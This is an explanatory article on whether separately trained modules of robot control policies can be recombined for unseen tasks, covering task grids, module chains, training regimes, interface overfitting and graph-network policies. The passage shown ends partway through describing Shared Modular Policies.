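# Modular neural policies: can separately trained modules be recombined to solve unseen tasks?

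## What does it mean to recombine the parts of a policy?

A modular neural policy is a controller made of several small neural networks, each responsible for one part of a task. In a robot, one network may handle the arm, another the object to grasp, and others an obstacle or the goal. Researchers build controllers this way because they hope to reuse the parts. If the network for one arm works with any object, and the network for one object works with any arm, an engineer can assemble a controller for an arm and an object that never occurred together in training. Programmers similarly reuse a function in many programs, but they decide in advance what it accepts and returns. With neural networks, training has to make the inputs and outputs of the parts compatible, and it may fail to do so.

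### Policies, rewards and demonstrations

A policy is a function that maps what an agent observes to the action it takes. Its usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, which Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, describes as a cycle. At each time step the agent observes the state of its surroundings (for a robot arm, its joint angles and velocities and the positions of nearby things). It takes an action, such as a set of motor torques, receives a number, the reward, and arrives in a new state. "Markov" stands for an assumption: the next state depends only on the present state and action, and earlier history adds nothing. The agent's aim is a high expected return, the sum of future rewards with later ones discounted:

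G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With a reward of 1 at every step and γ = 0.9, the return over an endless run is 10.

Two families of methods train policies. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions and shifts its policy towards those that bring more reward. In imitation learning, the network learns to reproduce an expert's demonstrations of the task, and the reward is often missing or unused (*Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, 2025). Modular policies exist in both families.

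Most learned policies are monolithic, meaning that a single network with no replaceable parts handles all tasks. A module is a replaceable part of a policy, and is itself a neural network with its own weights (the numbers that training adjusts). *Modular Deep Learning* (Pfeiffer, Ruder and colleagues, 2023), a survey that extends well beyond robotics, also requires that a module have one purpose and that the system reuse it consistently for that purpose. Ordinary networks do not reliably develop such modules on their own. The survey cites a 2021 study in which subnetworks inside a standard network tended not to be reused for similar subtasks, which is one reason why people build modules in by hand.

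### One empty cell

*Learning Modular Neural Network Policies for Multi-Task and Multi-Robot Transfer* (Devin, Gupta and colleagues, 2016) presents the problem as a grid of robots and tasks. Its example has two simulated arms with different numbers of joints and two tasks, opening a drawer and pushing a block. Suppose training covers three of the four robot-task combinations.

| | Open the drawer | Push the block |
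|---|---|---|
| Three-joint arm | in training | in training |
| Four-joint arm | in training | empty |

This grid illustrates most of the field's vocabulary. A factor is a dimension along which tasks differ, here the robot and the goal. An element is one value of a factor, such as the four-joint arm. A task is a cell, which pairs one arm with one goal (Devin and colleagues call the cell a "world" and use "task" for the column). Coverage means which cells, and how many, appear in training. The empty cell is a held-out combination, meaning that its elements all appear in training but never together. A policy solves it zero-shot if it succeeds without any training or data on that task.

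The four-joint arm's practice on the drawer provides information about how that arm moves, and the other arm's practice on the block provides information about how to push a block. Recombination would join the two so that the four-joint arm could push the block. A five-joint arm that appears nowhere in training is a harder case, because the training data contains no information about how it moves.

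The agent also needs to know which cell it is in. A task descriptor is an input that lists the elements of the current task. The simplest descriptor is a row of zeros and ones with one place per element. The empty cell in the grid above has the descriptor 0, 1, 0, 1, if the elements are in the order three-joint arm, four-joint arm, drawer, block. A descriptor can also be a sentence in plain language.

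Studies differ in how strictly they define "held out." Li, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Compositional Generalization for Embodied Manipulation*, train in two stages and exclude the tested robot–task pairs from both, because a pair excluded only from the second stage could still appear in the first. Their zero-shot policy still has the geometry, joint limits and tool calibration of every robot, and it may use the tool movements that another robot demonstrated.

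Using a large network does not by itself ensure success on missing pairs either. When Li and colleagues trained π0.5, a large pretrained robot policy, to output joint commands directly, it succeeded in 97.1% of simulated episodes on familiar pairs and 17.0% on missing ones.

### Sixteen parts, 256 tasks

With two arms and two goals, an engineer can simply train the fourth cell. The case for modules comes from larger grids. CompoSuite, a simulated benchmark for robot manipulation, has four factors with four elements each, which *Iterative Compositional Data Generation for Robot Control* (2025) lists in full:

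- robot arms: IIWA, Jaco, Panda, Gen3
- objects: box, dumbbell, plate, hollow box
- obstacles: none, a wall before the object, a doorway before the object, a wall before the goal
- objectives: pick and place, push, place on a shelf, drop in a trash can

Every choice of one element per factor is a task, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 tasks. One module per element makes 4 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 16 modules. In general, k factors of n elements give nᵏ tasks but need only n × k modules. Adding a fifth arm to CompoSuite would create 64 more tasks and require one more module. Mendez and Eaton (2022) express the same relation in *How to Reuse and Compose Knowledge for a Lifetime of Tasks* by saying that the number of components a learner needs grows with the logarithm of the number of tasks. With four elements per factor, 65,536 tasks would require 32 modules.

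This count of parts leaves open how much training they need. Four well-chosen CompoSuite tasks are enough to include every element once, but each module would then have trained with only one set of other modules, and nothing in its training would have pushed it to work with different ones. Devin and colleagues expected a module to become less dependent on the specific modules it is paired with as their number and variety grow, so the number of training tasks needed lies somewhere between four and 256.

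The count also takes for granted that a task really does come apart along its factors.

### The problem graph

Mendez, van Seijen and Eaton (2022), in *Modular Lifelong Reinforcement Learning via Neural Composition*, turned that assumption into a definition. A task is a composition of subproblems F₁, F₂, … if chaining the solutions to those subproblems gives the task's best policy:

π\*(s) = m₁ ∘ m₂ ∘ …

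The sign ∘ means that one function takes another's output as its input. Subproblems include finding a grip on an object and turning a planned motion into commands for a particular arm. The solution to each subproblem, mᵢ, maps an input space to an output space, and a module is a network that learns one such mapping.

The family of tasks then forms a graph. Some nodes are state spaces (what the agent can observe), some are action spaces (what it can do), and the rest are solutions to subproblems. A task fixes a state node to start from and an action node to end at, and a policy is a path between them. Mendez and colleagues use only simple paths and arrange the modules in layers, one per subproblem, though loops and parallel branches are possible in principle.

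In this picture, the four-joint arm's missing policy runs from the state node through the block-pushing module to the module for that arm, and out to its motors. Training has used both modules, but only in combination with others, so it has never used the edge between them. That edge carries the interface, which may be a learned vector or a physical quantity such as the tool's position and orientation. Held-out combinations therefore test the interfaces at least as much as the modules. Mendez and colleagues give a robot example with the same structure, in which an agent that can handle a milk carton with the IIWA arm and a cereal box with the Panda arm should be able to handle the milk carton with the Panda.

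A person or an algorithm has to pick the path through the modules. If the agent has a task descriptor and has learned how descriptors correspond to paths, it can assemble the policy immediately, so zero-shot success is possible. Without a descriptor, it must try combinations and use the reward to find one that works. That can still be much faster than learning from scratch, but it isn't zero-shot because it uses data from the new task.

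The definition alone rules out little because, as Mendez and Eaton observe, any function can count as a chain of other functions. It becomes substantive with the assumption that one limited set of subproblems serves every task the agent will meet. They place this assumption between two more familiar ones, that tasks share nothing and that a single solution fits them all. The graph is therefore a hypothesis about a set of tasks and can be false, and they warn that building the assumption into a learner may hurt performance where tasks are not related in this way.

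### Three things that "composition" can mean

The chain in the problem graph is an example of functional composition, in which several modules act together at every time step, each feeding the next. Reinforcement learning has a longer tradition of temporal composition, in which each module controls the agent until the next takes over. Mendez and Eaton contrast the two using an IIWA arm that picks up a can and puts it down elsewhere. Dividing the arm's policy by time gives the skills grasp, lift and place, while dividing it by function gives grip detection, trajectory planning and motor control, which all run at every time step.

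The two cuts make different parts reusable. The grasping skill can be reused when the same arm has to put something on a shelf. The grip detector and the planner can be reused on a different arm, with only the motor module replaced. A grasping skill that outputs IIWA joint commands can't be used directly in another arm's row of the grid.

Skills and functional modules also fail in different places. A skill is a complete policy plus a rule for when to stop. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems*, define their modules this way and run four in order: reach, grasp, lift and place. A sequence like this fails when one skill stops in a position from which the next cannot start. Functional modules connect through an interface inside the controller, so the second module must be able to use the first one's output at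 every step.

Another approach combines whole policies, typically by adding up their value functions, which estimate the return to expect from each state. An agent that has learned goals A and B separately can then pursue "A and B" or "A or B". The theory behind this method is attractive, but Mendez and Eaton note that it applies only to components that each solve an entire reinforcement learning problem. An arm does not define a problem with its own reward, so adding value functions does not produce a module for it.

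A designer can build each skill out of functional modules. Mendez and Eaton thought this could greatly reduce the amount of data needed, and reported in 2022 that nobody had yet investigated it.

### Trained together, in sequence or apart

The term "separately trained" is loose. Modules with separate weights may still have been trained together, and the literature covers at least three training situations.

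The mildest form of separate training is to train modules jointly in varied combinations, so that they can be separated afterwards. Devin and colleagues collect experience from all the training cells, pass each cell's data through the pair of modules for that cell, and update everything together. A module that occurs in several cells has the same weights in all of them. The block-pushing module is therefore updated through every arm module it is paired with, and the interface settles into a form that suits all of them.

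In sequential training, the agent learns one task at a time and cannot go back for more practice, so a module trained early has to work with modules that do not exist yet. Mendez and colleagues start from modules trained on the first few tasks. For each new task, the agent selects a combination of modules, practises on a copy of them, and only then updates the originals. During the update, it replays stored data from earlier tasks so that the modules keep what they learned from those tasks.

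When modules are trained in complete isolation, none is exposed to another module or its data before assembly. Existing examples tend to avoid the hardest version of this problem, in which one module must take another's internal signals as input. Qin and colleagues retrain skills independently, but the skills run in turns, so none has to do this. *Multi-Modal Decentralized Reinforcement Learning for Modular Reconfigurable Lunar Robots* (Mishra, Santra and colleagues, 2025) trains one policy for wheels and others for limbs, each controlling its own hardware. It then combines them on robots in configurations absent from training, including in field tests on moon-like ground.

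An example from language processing is closer to functional composition. Pfeiffer and colleagues describe a module for the Guaraní language and a module for grammatical parsing. The two have to be trained separately because annotated Guaraní sentences are lacking, but they still work together. However, both plug into the same pretrained network, which gives them a common internal code. Two networks trained separately from random starting weights lack this common code, so a given number in one module's output may not correspond to anything the receiving module can use.

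Most work called "modular" uses joint training. Mendez and Eaton concluded in 2022 that research on composition had mainly studied the simpler case, in which the agent trains on all tasks at once, and that few studies had the agent learn tasks one after another. Benchmarks also favor the simpler case. According to *Benchmarking World Models for Continual Learning on Compositional Tasks* (2026), those that make the structure of manipulation tasks explicit, including CompoSuite, evaluate it only with a fixed set of training tasks.

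Whether separately trained modules recombine therefore needs three answers, and a good result under joint training does not settle the other two. Mendez and colleagues got different results from joint and sequential training in the same paper. In a simple grid world, their jointly trained modules performed well on unseen combinations with no further training. When they trained modules in sequence on simulated robot arms, they had to change the learning procedure to make training work on every task, and the change often eliminated zero-shot transfer.

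## How is a policy built from one module per robot, object, obstacle and goal?

Joint training lets modules adapt to one another before they are recombined. Devin and colleagues used it in 2016 for a policy with a task module and a robot module, and Mendez and colleagues later extended the design to a longer chain of modules. How the modules are connected determines which ones adapt to each other, and therefore how the policy can fail on a combination not seen in training.

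### A task module inside a robot module

The policy of Devin and colleagues outputs a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) over motor commands. The two modules compute its mean:

mean command = f_r(g_k(o_T), o_R)

The task module g_k first takes o_T, the part of the observation that concerns the task, such as a camera image or the coordinates of a block and its target, and turns it into a vector of numbers. The robot module f_r takes that vector together with o_R, which holds the joint angles, joint velocities and other readings from the robot's own sensors, and outputs the mean command, for instance one torque per joint. Training also sets the width of the bell curve, which stays the same whatever the robot observes.

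Each task k has its own module g, and each robot r has its own module f. The policy for pushing the block with the four-joint arm is f₄(g_block(o_T), o_R), whether or not those two modules were trained together. The task module comes first because Devin and colleagues expected the task to shape the plan and the robot to shape the motor output. They do not specify what the vector passed between the modules should mean, so it could encode a direction in which to move the arm or something no person could interpret.

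Devin and colleagues give the task module one input that describes the robot. This is the position of the end-effector (the tip of the arm, where the gripper or tool sits), which they include because every robot has an end-effector. The task module can then use the distance from the tip to the block without any information about how many joints the arm has.

In Devin and colleagues' camera-based tasks, nearly all of the policy's input comes from the image. An image of 80 by 64 pixels in three colors supplies 15,360 numbers. Each joint supplies an angle and a velocity, so a three-joint arm adds six numbers and a four-joint arm adds eight. The layers that process the image form the task module, and the last few layers form the robot module. Devin and colleagues adapted this layout from an earlier network that turned images into motor commands. They cut the network at one layer so that either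 part could be swapped for another module of the same kind.

### What has to split

The problem has to come apart at the same place as the network. Devin and colleagues assume that the observation divides into o_T and o_R, that the underlying state x divides in the same way into x_T and x_R, and that the cost does too. Cost is reward with the sign reversed, so lower is better. With u for the motor command, the assumption reads:

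c(x, u) = c_R(x_R, u) + c_T(x_T)

For block pushing, c_T could be the distance between the block and its target, regardless of which arm is used, and c_R could be a penalty on large torques, regardless of the task. Devin and colleagues call this split reasonable because costs tend to consist of object locations and torque penalties. A penalty for squeezing a fragile object too hard would not fit the split, since it depends on the motor command and the object together.

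They also assume that every robot can achieve every task. The formula adds another restriction, because the task module g_k has no input that identifies the arm. Suppose a short arm has to push the block from the left and a long arm has to push it from the right. The task module can't select the right plan unless the position of the tip identifies the arm. The robot module would have to select it using only the vector and its own joint readings.

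Each additional factor adds a module. Devin and colleagues allow the modules to be connected in any directed acyclic graph, meaning that the connections never loop back. Each module receives the observation for its own factor plus the outputs of the modules that point to it, and the last module outputs the command. For example, an obstacle module and an object module could both feed the robot module, or the obstacle module could feed the object module. Devin and colleagues described this general case but ran their experiments with two factors.

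### One update in a grid of two robots and two tasks

The grid of two arms and two tasks needs four modules: f₃ and f₄ for the three-joint and four-joint arms, and g_drawer and g_block for the tasks. Training again leaves out the four-joint arm with the block. The drawer and block cells for the three-joint arm use the same f₃ weights, which is called weight tying.

In each round of training, the learner computes a loss (a measure of error) for each of the three training cells and adds up the losses. Devin and colleagues use guided policy search, in which a simple optimizer first finds small controllers that each work from one starting position. The modular network then learns to reproduce those controllers' commands, so the loss is the gap between its commands and theirs. Other reinforcement learning methods could replace guided policy search.

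The update follows the chain rule of calculus. Let L be the loss in one cell, θ_r the weights of its robot module and θ_k the weights of its task module:

∂L/∂θ_r = ∂L/∂f_r · ∂f_r/∂θ_r

∂L/∂θ_k = ∂L/∂f_r · ∂f_r/∂g_k · ∂g_k/∂θ_k

The correction to the task module passes through the robot module, which gives the middle factor ∂f_r/∂g_k in the second line. No other module's weights appear in either line, so training on a cell updates only the two modules it uses.

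In a toy version with one weight per module and without the robot's own observation, g_block multiplies its input by 1 and f₃ multiplies the result by 2. For an input of 1, the policy outputs 2. If the right command is 3, the error is 2 − 3 = −1. With half the squared error as the loss, the gradient is −1 × 1 = −1 for the weight of f₃ and −1 × 2 = −2 for the weight of g_block. A gradient descent step of size 0.1 raises the weight of f₃ from 2 to 2.1 and that of g_block from 1 to 1.2. The policy now outputs 2.52, which is closer to 3.

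This one step, on data from one cell, changes the policy in three cells. The three-joint arm's commands for the drawer grow by 5%, because they also pass through f₃. The four-joint arm's commands for the block grow by 20%, because they would pass through g_block, although that policy has never run. Only the four-joint arm's drawer policy stays as it was. In a full round, the learner adds the gradients from all three training cells, and each module receives corrections from these:

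| Module | Cells that update it |
|---|---|
| f₃ (three-joint arm) | drawer, block |
| f₄ (four-joint arm) | drawer |
| g_drawer | three-joint arm, four-joint arm |
| g_block | three-joint arm |

The empty cell needs f₄ and g_block, the only two modules that were each trained with just one other module. g_block was trained with f₃, and f₄ with g_drawer. f₄ and g_block can become compatible only indirectly, through the training that f₃ and g_drawer had together, because no gradient updates either module based on how well f₄ can use g_block's output.

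Summing over cells also requires different robot-task combinations to train simultaneously, which in a real laboratory might mean running several robots at once. Devin and colleagues list this requirement as a limitation.

### Receptors

Modules that never trained together may not share an interface, even when every combination in training works. Devin and colleagues warn that a robot module may overfit the training combinations and develop separate "receptors" for different tasks instead of one input format for all of them.

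Suppose the interface consists of two numbers. The drawer module puts its signal in the first and leaves the second at zero, and the block module does the reverse. The three-joint arm is trained on both tasks, so f₃ learns to respond well to each number and its training error is low. The four-joint arm is trained only on the drawer. Its second input is always zero, so the weights on that input receive zero gradient and keep their random starting values. If an engineer then connects f₄ to g_block, the whole signal passes through those untrained weights, and the arm moves arbitrarily.

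Devin and colleagues use two measures against this. One is to narrow the interface by limiting how many numbers the task module can output. If the interface in the example had only one number, both task modules would have to use it, and f₄ would be trained on it. A realistic network uses a longer vector, but if the vector is still compact, it has little room for a separate code for each training combination.

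They combine this with dropout, which sets a random subset of a network's internal signals to zero in each batch of training data. In the two-number example, the drawer signal would vanish whenever dropout removed the first number. Training on the resulting errors would teach g_drawer to copy the signal into the second number, and f₄ would then learn to respond to both.

Neither a narrow interface nor dropout rules out receptors. A single number can hold two codes, with values below 1 for the drawer and above 1 for the block, and a robot module with several layers can respond differently to the two ranges. An interface can also be too narrow to carry the information the arm needs. Devin and colleagues found that overfitting was a problem with three robots and three tasks, but they did not test the design without the narrow interface or without dropout, so the contribution of each is unknown.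 The complete design did solve some held-out combinations zero-shot. Training the four-joint arm on more tasks would address the problem more directly.

### From two modules to four

In the robot tasks of Mendez and colleagues, three things vary, and the modules run in the order obstacle, object, robot. CompoSuite adds the objective as a fourth factor. Hussing, Mendez-Mendez and colleagues (2023), in *Robotic Manipulation Datasets for Offline Compositional Reinforcement Learning*, describe the resulting chain layer by layer:

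obstacle → object → objective → robot

Each task uses four of the 16 modules. In the jointly trained version, the task descriptor determines which four, and they stay fixed throughout the task. Other designs use a network that switches or blends modules as the state changes.

Mendez and colleagues order the modules by what each step depends on. In their grid world, an agent has to get past a row of static objects, such as lava or a wall with a door, and reach a target of a certain color. Dealing with the static objects requires no information about the target, but planning a way to the target requires information about the static objects. The module that moves the agent needs information about both. They applied the same reasoning to robot arms and chose the order by hand.

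Every module after the first has two small networks. The pre-processing network turns the module's own part of the state into a vector. The module places this vector next to the output of the previous module, and the post-processing network turns the combined vector into the module's output. Hussing and colleagues give these sizes, in which a layer of 32 is one that computes 32 numbers:

| Module | Own part of the state | Pre-processing | Post-processing |
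|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | obstacle position | one layer of 32 | none |
| Object | object position | one layer of 32 | one layer of 32 |
| Objective | goal position | two layers of 64 | one layer of 64 |
| Robot | joints and gripper | three layers of 64 | output layer of 8 |

The eight outputs are target angles for the arm's seven joints and a command for the gripper.

The state contains positions, which do not distinguish a plate from a dumbbell. The weights of the plate module therefore have to encode whatever is special about handling a plate, such as gripping it by the edge, and choosing that module gives the policy this information.

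In the three-module version, the last stage of the robot module is a linear layer, so the command is the sum of two terms, apart from a function that limits its size. One term depends only on the robot module's own inputs, and the other only on the vector that arrives from the rest of the chain. The joint angles therefore can't change how the robot module responds to that vector. The f_r of Devin and colleagues can mix the vector with the robot's own inputs across several layers, which gives it more freedom to adapt a plan to the arm's posture but also more capacity for separate receptors.

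Reinforcement learning often trains a second network, called a critic, alongside the policy to estimate the return. Mendez and colleagues build the critic for their robot tasks from a separate set of modules in the same arrangement, and its robot module also takes the action as input. Even with both sets of modules, the modular version had 165,970 trainable weights, compared with 1,040,304 for separate networks for all 48 robot tasks.

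### Giving each module only its own part of the state

Early on, Mendez and colleagues considered and rejected a more obvious chain, in which the first module receives the entire state and passes everything along. The obstacle module would then have to pass on the object's position, the goal and the arm's joint angles as well as deal with the obstacle, because the later modules would have no other source for them.

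This makes the modules depend on one another in ways unrelated to their functions. If the wall module and the doorway module encode joint angles differently, replacing one with the other garbles the joint angles the robot module receives. Retraining the first module causes the same problem for every module after it. Mendez and colleagues call these dependencies brittle. They consider them tolerable when the modules train on all tasks together, but not when modules have to work in new combinations after training on just a few tasks in sequence.

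When the state is divided among the modules, the robot module receives the joint angles directly, whichever obstacle module is in use. The obstacle module therefore only has to output what matters about the obstacle. This limits what its output can contain, which makes it easier for all obstacle modules to learn outputs that every object module can use.

Mendez and colleagues tested this in the grid world by training both kinds of chain jointly and running them on unseen combinations. The chain with a divided state needed far less data to generalize. They also gave the divided input to their baseline agents because it worked substantially better there, even though each of those agents learned a single task and never recombined anything. Recombination may therefore not be the only reason for the improvement, since removing irrelevant inputs apparently makes each task easier to learn.

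*Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* (2026) gives a theoretical argument for the same conclusion in a different setting, where robots follow instructions with several steps. It derives an upper limit on how much worse a policy can do on new combinations of familiar steps. One part of this limit shrinks only with broader training coverage. The rest depends more on how the policy uses the instruction, and may shrink if the policy responds only to the current step. The inactive steps are irrelevant inputs in this setting, as the states of other factors are in the chain.

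Dividing the state takes prior knowledge of which numbers belong to which module. This is simple in the grid world, where five of the observation's seven layers show static objects, one shows the target and one shows the agent. Hussing and colleagues list as a limitation of their datasets that the observations are symbolic and explicitly reveal the structure of the tasks. A camera image is not divided this way. Devin and colleagues gave the whole image to the task module, which has to separate the arm from the objects itself if the image shows both.

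The division between modules is also deliberately incomplete. Mendez and colleagues describe the object with 14 numbers, which include its position and orientation relative to the end-effector. Like the task module of Devin and colleagues, the object module therefore receives some information about the arm, but in a form common to all arms.

### One shared controller in the middle

In *Compositional Interfaces for Compositional Generalization*, Luketina, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) vary how the agent observes, how it acts and what instruction it has to follow. Each type of observation, such as a view from above or from the side, has its own perception module, and each set of possible actions has its own action module. All combinations share a single controller network, which sits between the perception and action modules.

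At each step, the perception module turns the observation into a vector. The controller takes this vector, the instruction and an identifier for the type of action, and outputs another vector, which the action module turns into an action. Devin and colleagues use separate task modules, but here the controller, an ordinary monolithic network, handles every instruction. Following an instruction in a new setting therefore depends on that network.

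*Transfer in Sequential Decision Making* (Luketina, 2023), a doctoral thesis that contains the same study, describes the test environment. An agent moves around a grid with balls, boxes, keys and snakes in four colors, and has to carry out an instruction that involves them. Each of the six observation types occurs in 40 combinations with actions and instructions, which makes 240 environments. In one set of experiments, Luketina left a random share of the environments, for instance a quarter, out of training and tested the agent on them. In a harder version, the environments left out always included a set of 20 particularly difficult ones and made up 8%, 32% or 55% of the total.

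Luketina and colleagues report that the agent generalized to unseen combinations of observation, action and instruction, even when these were harder than those in training. The agent was compared with others that had each trained on a single environment.

The wiring helps to explain why this could be easier than filling the empty cell in the grid of arms, where the robot module has to take vectors from a task module it has never been connected to. With a shared controller, an unseen pairing of perception and action modules contains no new connection, because both modules have already trained with the controller in other environments. Only the route through the controller is new. The risk of receptors remains, because the controller receives the action identifier and could develop a separate way of handling each type of action. But that risk is now in a network that trains on every environment,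 and so gets far more varied data than any single module.

The same wiring makes it possible to add modules later. Luketina trained the controller and the action modules on environments that excluded one type of observation, then added a perception module for that type and trained only the new module. The new module had up to 2,048 training episodes from each of the 40 environments with the new observation. Luketina and colleagues found that the agent could quickly incorporate a new type of observation this way. This shows that a module can learn to fit an interface that other modules learned without it, although it is not zero-shot transfer.

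Li and colleagues apply a related idea to real types of robot arm, but they fix the interface before training the policy. They first train a shared set of action coordinates, with a decoder for each robot that translates them into its own commands. Then they freeze the decoders and train a policy to predict actions in the shared coordinates. The policy locates objects, times contact and corrects errors. Each decoder translates one moment at a time, so the researchers can train the interface on demonstrations in which robots make the same movement at different speeds. In Devin and colleagues' design, by contrast, the modules on both sides of the interface change throughout training.

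## How do graph networks reuse one module for every object or body part?

The chains described so far use a separate module for each element and can handle only one object at a time. If a second plate appears on the table, the chain has no input for its position. A graph network removes this limit by treating each thing in the scene as a node and running the same module at every node of the same type. Ten plates use ten copies of one module, all with identical weights. Joints and limbs can be nodes too, so one controller can run bodies of different shapes.

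A policy built this way can run on scenes it never trained on, but whether it acts well in them depends on what is new. A scene may contain more copies of a known type, such as a fourth cube, or it may combine known types that never occurred together in training. A policy that handles extra copies may still fail on new combinations.

### One round of message passing

A graph consists of nodes and of edges that connect some of them. Each node v holds a vector h_v, which at first describes the thing the node stands for, such as a cube and its position. In message passing, each node updates its vector using messages from its neighbors. *DOM-Q-NET* (2019), a paper on agents that operate web pages, gives the general form, which without edge features is:

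m_v = Σ M(h_v, h_w), with one term for each neighbor w

new h_v = U(h_v, m_v)

A small network, M, computes the message from node w to node v. Another small network, U, combines the sum of the messages v receives with v's own vector. After one or more rounds of message passing, a readout network turns the nodes' vectors into an action.

In a simplified example, a gripper and three cubes sit on a line, and each is a node connected to every other. Each node holds one number, its position in centimeters. M subtracts the receiver's number from the sender's, and U adds a tenth of the summed messages to the receiver's number. A real policy would learn both functions and use long vectors instead of single numbers.

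| Node | Position | Messages received | Sum | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper | 0 | 2, 5, 6 | 13 | 1.3 |
| Cube A | 2 | −2, 3, 4 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Cube B | 5 | −5, −3, 1 | −7 | 4.3 |
| Cube C | 6 | −6, −4, −1 | −11 | 4.9 |

The gripper's new value depends on all three cubes, and the readout network could turn it into a small move to the right. In a second round, each cube's message also depends on the messages that cube received in the first. With learned functions, the gripper's vector could then encode that cube B is in front of cube C.

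All four rows use the same M and U, so training updates the same weights whichever cube an error involves. Because a gripper differs from a cube, some designs give each type its own first network, which converts the raw description into a vector of a common length. Others add a feature that identifies the type.

### Any order, any number

If cubes A and B swap labels, the gripper receives 5, 2, 6 instead of 2, 5, 6, and the sum is still 13. The sum is permutation invariant, meaning that it is the same for every ordering of its inputs. An ordinary network that takes all positions as one long vector lacks this property because it has separate weights for the first and second cube. It has to learn from data that the 6 possible orders of three cubes, or the 720 orders of six cubes, are equivalent.

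A sum also accepts any number of terms. If a fourth cube sits at position 7, the gripper receives 2, 5, 6 and 7, which add up to 20, and neither M nor U needs new weights. This is why a trained graph network has a well-defined output for graphs of any size, as *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) points out.

That output can still be wrong. Adding a fourth cube raises the gripper's new value from 1.3 to 2.0, and a readout network trained with three cubes may never have received a number that large. Averaging the messages would make the jump smaller, but it would also dilute information. If only one cube matters, its message makes up a third of the average with three cubes and a tenth with ten.

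### Three cubes in training, six in the test

*Policy Architectures for Compositional Generalization in Control* (Zhou, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines a class of tasks with this symmetry, called entity-factored Markov decision processes. The state consists of the robot's state u and the states e₁, …, e_N of N entities, such as cubes or switches. Each entity has a subgoal gᵢ, such as a place on the table. The reward combines one term r(eᵢ, gᵢ, u) per entity, for example by requiring that all subgoals be met, or at least one. Neither the reward nor the physics depends on the order of the entities. The entities can still differ, because eᵢ may include identifying features.

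Zhou and colleagues prove that the optimal policy then does not depend on the order either. Their proof uses value iteration, which starts from a guess about the return from each state and improves it step by step. The first guess is zero for every state, so it is the same for all orders. Each step adds the reward to the future values from the previous step, and neither depends on the order. The final values therefore do not depend on it, and neither does the choice of the best action.

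They build two policies with this property. The first uses an architecture called Deep Sets:

action = ρ( Σ φ(u, eᵢ, gᵢ) )

The shared module φ processes each object together with its subgoal and the robot's state, and ρ turns the sum of φ's outputs into an action. In the main experiments ρ is a single linear layer, so before the final step that limits its size, the action is a sum of one contribution per object, and no contribution depends on the other objects.

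The second policy uses self-attention, in which objects exchange information before the sum. The policy computes a query, a key and a value from each object's vector. Comparing one object's query with every object's key gives a set of scores, which the softmax function turns into weights that add up to 1. The object's new vector is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight. This amounts to message passing in which every node is a neighbor of every other and the strength of each connection depends on the nodes' vectors.

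Zhou and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm by reinforcement learning to push three cubes into place or flip three switches, then tested it with one to six cubes or switches. They compared two kinds of policy, Deep Sets and self-attention, with a hand-written controller that handles one object at a time and uses a separately trained policy for each subtask. Both kinds matched or beat the controller in most tests, and clearly beat it with six switches. The self-attention policy did poorly with a single object, perhaps because it had learned to rely on other objects being present.

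An ordinary network never learned to push three cubes. It learned to handle three switches but failed completely with more. Zhou and colleagues had reserved inputs for extra switches and filled them with zeros during training, so information about the fourth switch reached the network through untrained weights, as in the receptor example.

Zhou and colleagues switched off collisions between cubes in the main pushing tests to make training easier, so the cubes could pass through one another. When they switched collisions on, success fell by about 15% for all methods, and self-attention often overtook Deep Sets. This fits the structure of the two policies, since Deep Sets sums a separate contribution from each cube and has no good way to represent one cube blocking another.

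### One cube among many

Mambelli, Träuble and colleagues (2022) judged attention less favorably in *Compositional Multi-Object Reinforcement Learning with Linear Relation Networks*. Their simulated three-fingered robot must push or lift one selected cube to a target, while the other cubes only get in the way. The goal description includes an identifier for the selected cube. All agents in the main experiment trained with exactly three cubes.

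The linear relation network that they propose compares every object with the goal and with nothing else:

z = LayerNorm( f( Σ g(oᵢ, o_goal) ) )

Here oᵢ is the vector of a cube or finger, g is a shared network of four layers, and f is a linear map. Layer normalization rescales the numbers in the result to a fixed mean and spread, which counteracts the growth of the sum as objects are added. Another small network turns z into an action. With nine cubes and three fingers, this design computes 12 relations, compared with 169 for a version that relates every object to every other.

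Both versions kept their training performance in every test, including scenes with nine distractor cubes. The attention agent's success dropped whenever cubes were added or removed. It failed entirely with more than two extra cubes, and it could not reliably move a cube that was alone in the arena.

In further tests, the agent could not learn even the three-cube task without the comparison to the goal. With an average in place of layer normalization, it learned the task, but its success declined as cubes were added. The standard version used 25 numbers for z. Reducing this to 10 lowered success to about 60% with nine objects, and increasing it to 100 lowered success by about 20% with nine distractors.

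Mambelli and colleagues conclude that earlier attention and graph architectures fail to generalize when the number of objects changes, but they tested only one attention design. The linear relation network is itself close to a graph network in which every object sends a message to the goal. It also resembles Deep Sets, which also applies one shared function to each object and adds up the results. Both studies therefore support the view that summing extrapolates well, but their findings on attention conflict.

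Differences between the tasks may explain the disagreement. Each object in Zhou and colleagues' tasks has its own subgoal, whereas Mambelli and colleagues' task requires attention to pick out one cube among others. The softmax weight on that cube depends on how many others there are. If the selected cube scores 2 and each distractor scores 0, the selected cube gets 79% of the weight among three cubes, 45% among ten, and 100% when it is alone. A network trained with three cubes could therefore fail with either more or fewer. Neither study tests this explanation, and the two also used different robots and training methods.

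### One module for every limb

A robot's body is a graph, with joints or limbs as nodes and physical connections as edges. *NerveNet* (Wang, Liao and colleagues) used this graph to build a policy for simulated walking and crawling robots. *Grid-to-Graph* (2021) describes *NerveNet*'s policy as the first known reinforcement learning policy in the form of a graph network. An encoder turns each joint's readings into a vector, several rounds of message passing update that vector, and a decoder turns the result into the mean of the joint's motor command. A body with more joints has more nodes, so the policy produces more commands.

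*NerveNet* (Wang, 2017), a master's thesis on the same system, defines two tests. In size transfer, a policy trained on a small body controls a larger one made of the same repeated parts. In disability transfer, some parts of the body stop working. The test bodies included centipedes of various lengths. The *NerveNet* model was the only one that could walk on new centipedes without further training, while agents with other networks usually could not even move forward. On standard single-body tasks, it did about as well as an ordinary network.

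Huang, Mordatch and Pathak (2020), in *One Policy to Control Them All*, made a single module serve every limb of every body. They call the design Shared Modular Policies. Messages travel up from the ends of the limbs to the torso and then back down:

message to parent = π₁(own sensors, messages from children)

torque and messages to children = π₂(own upward message, message from parent)

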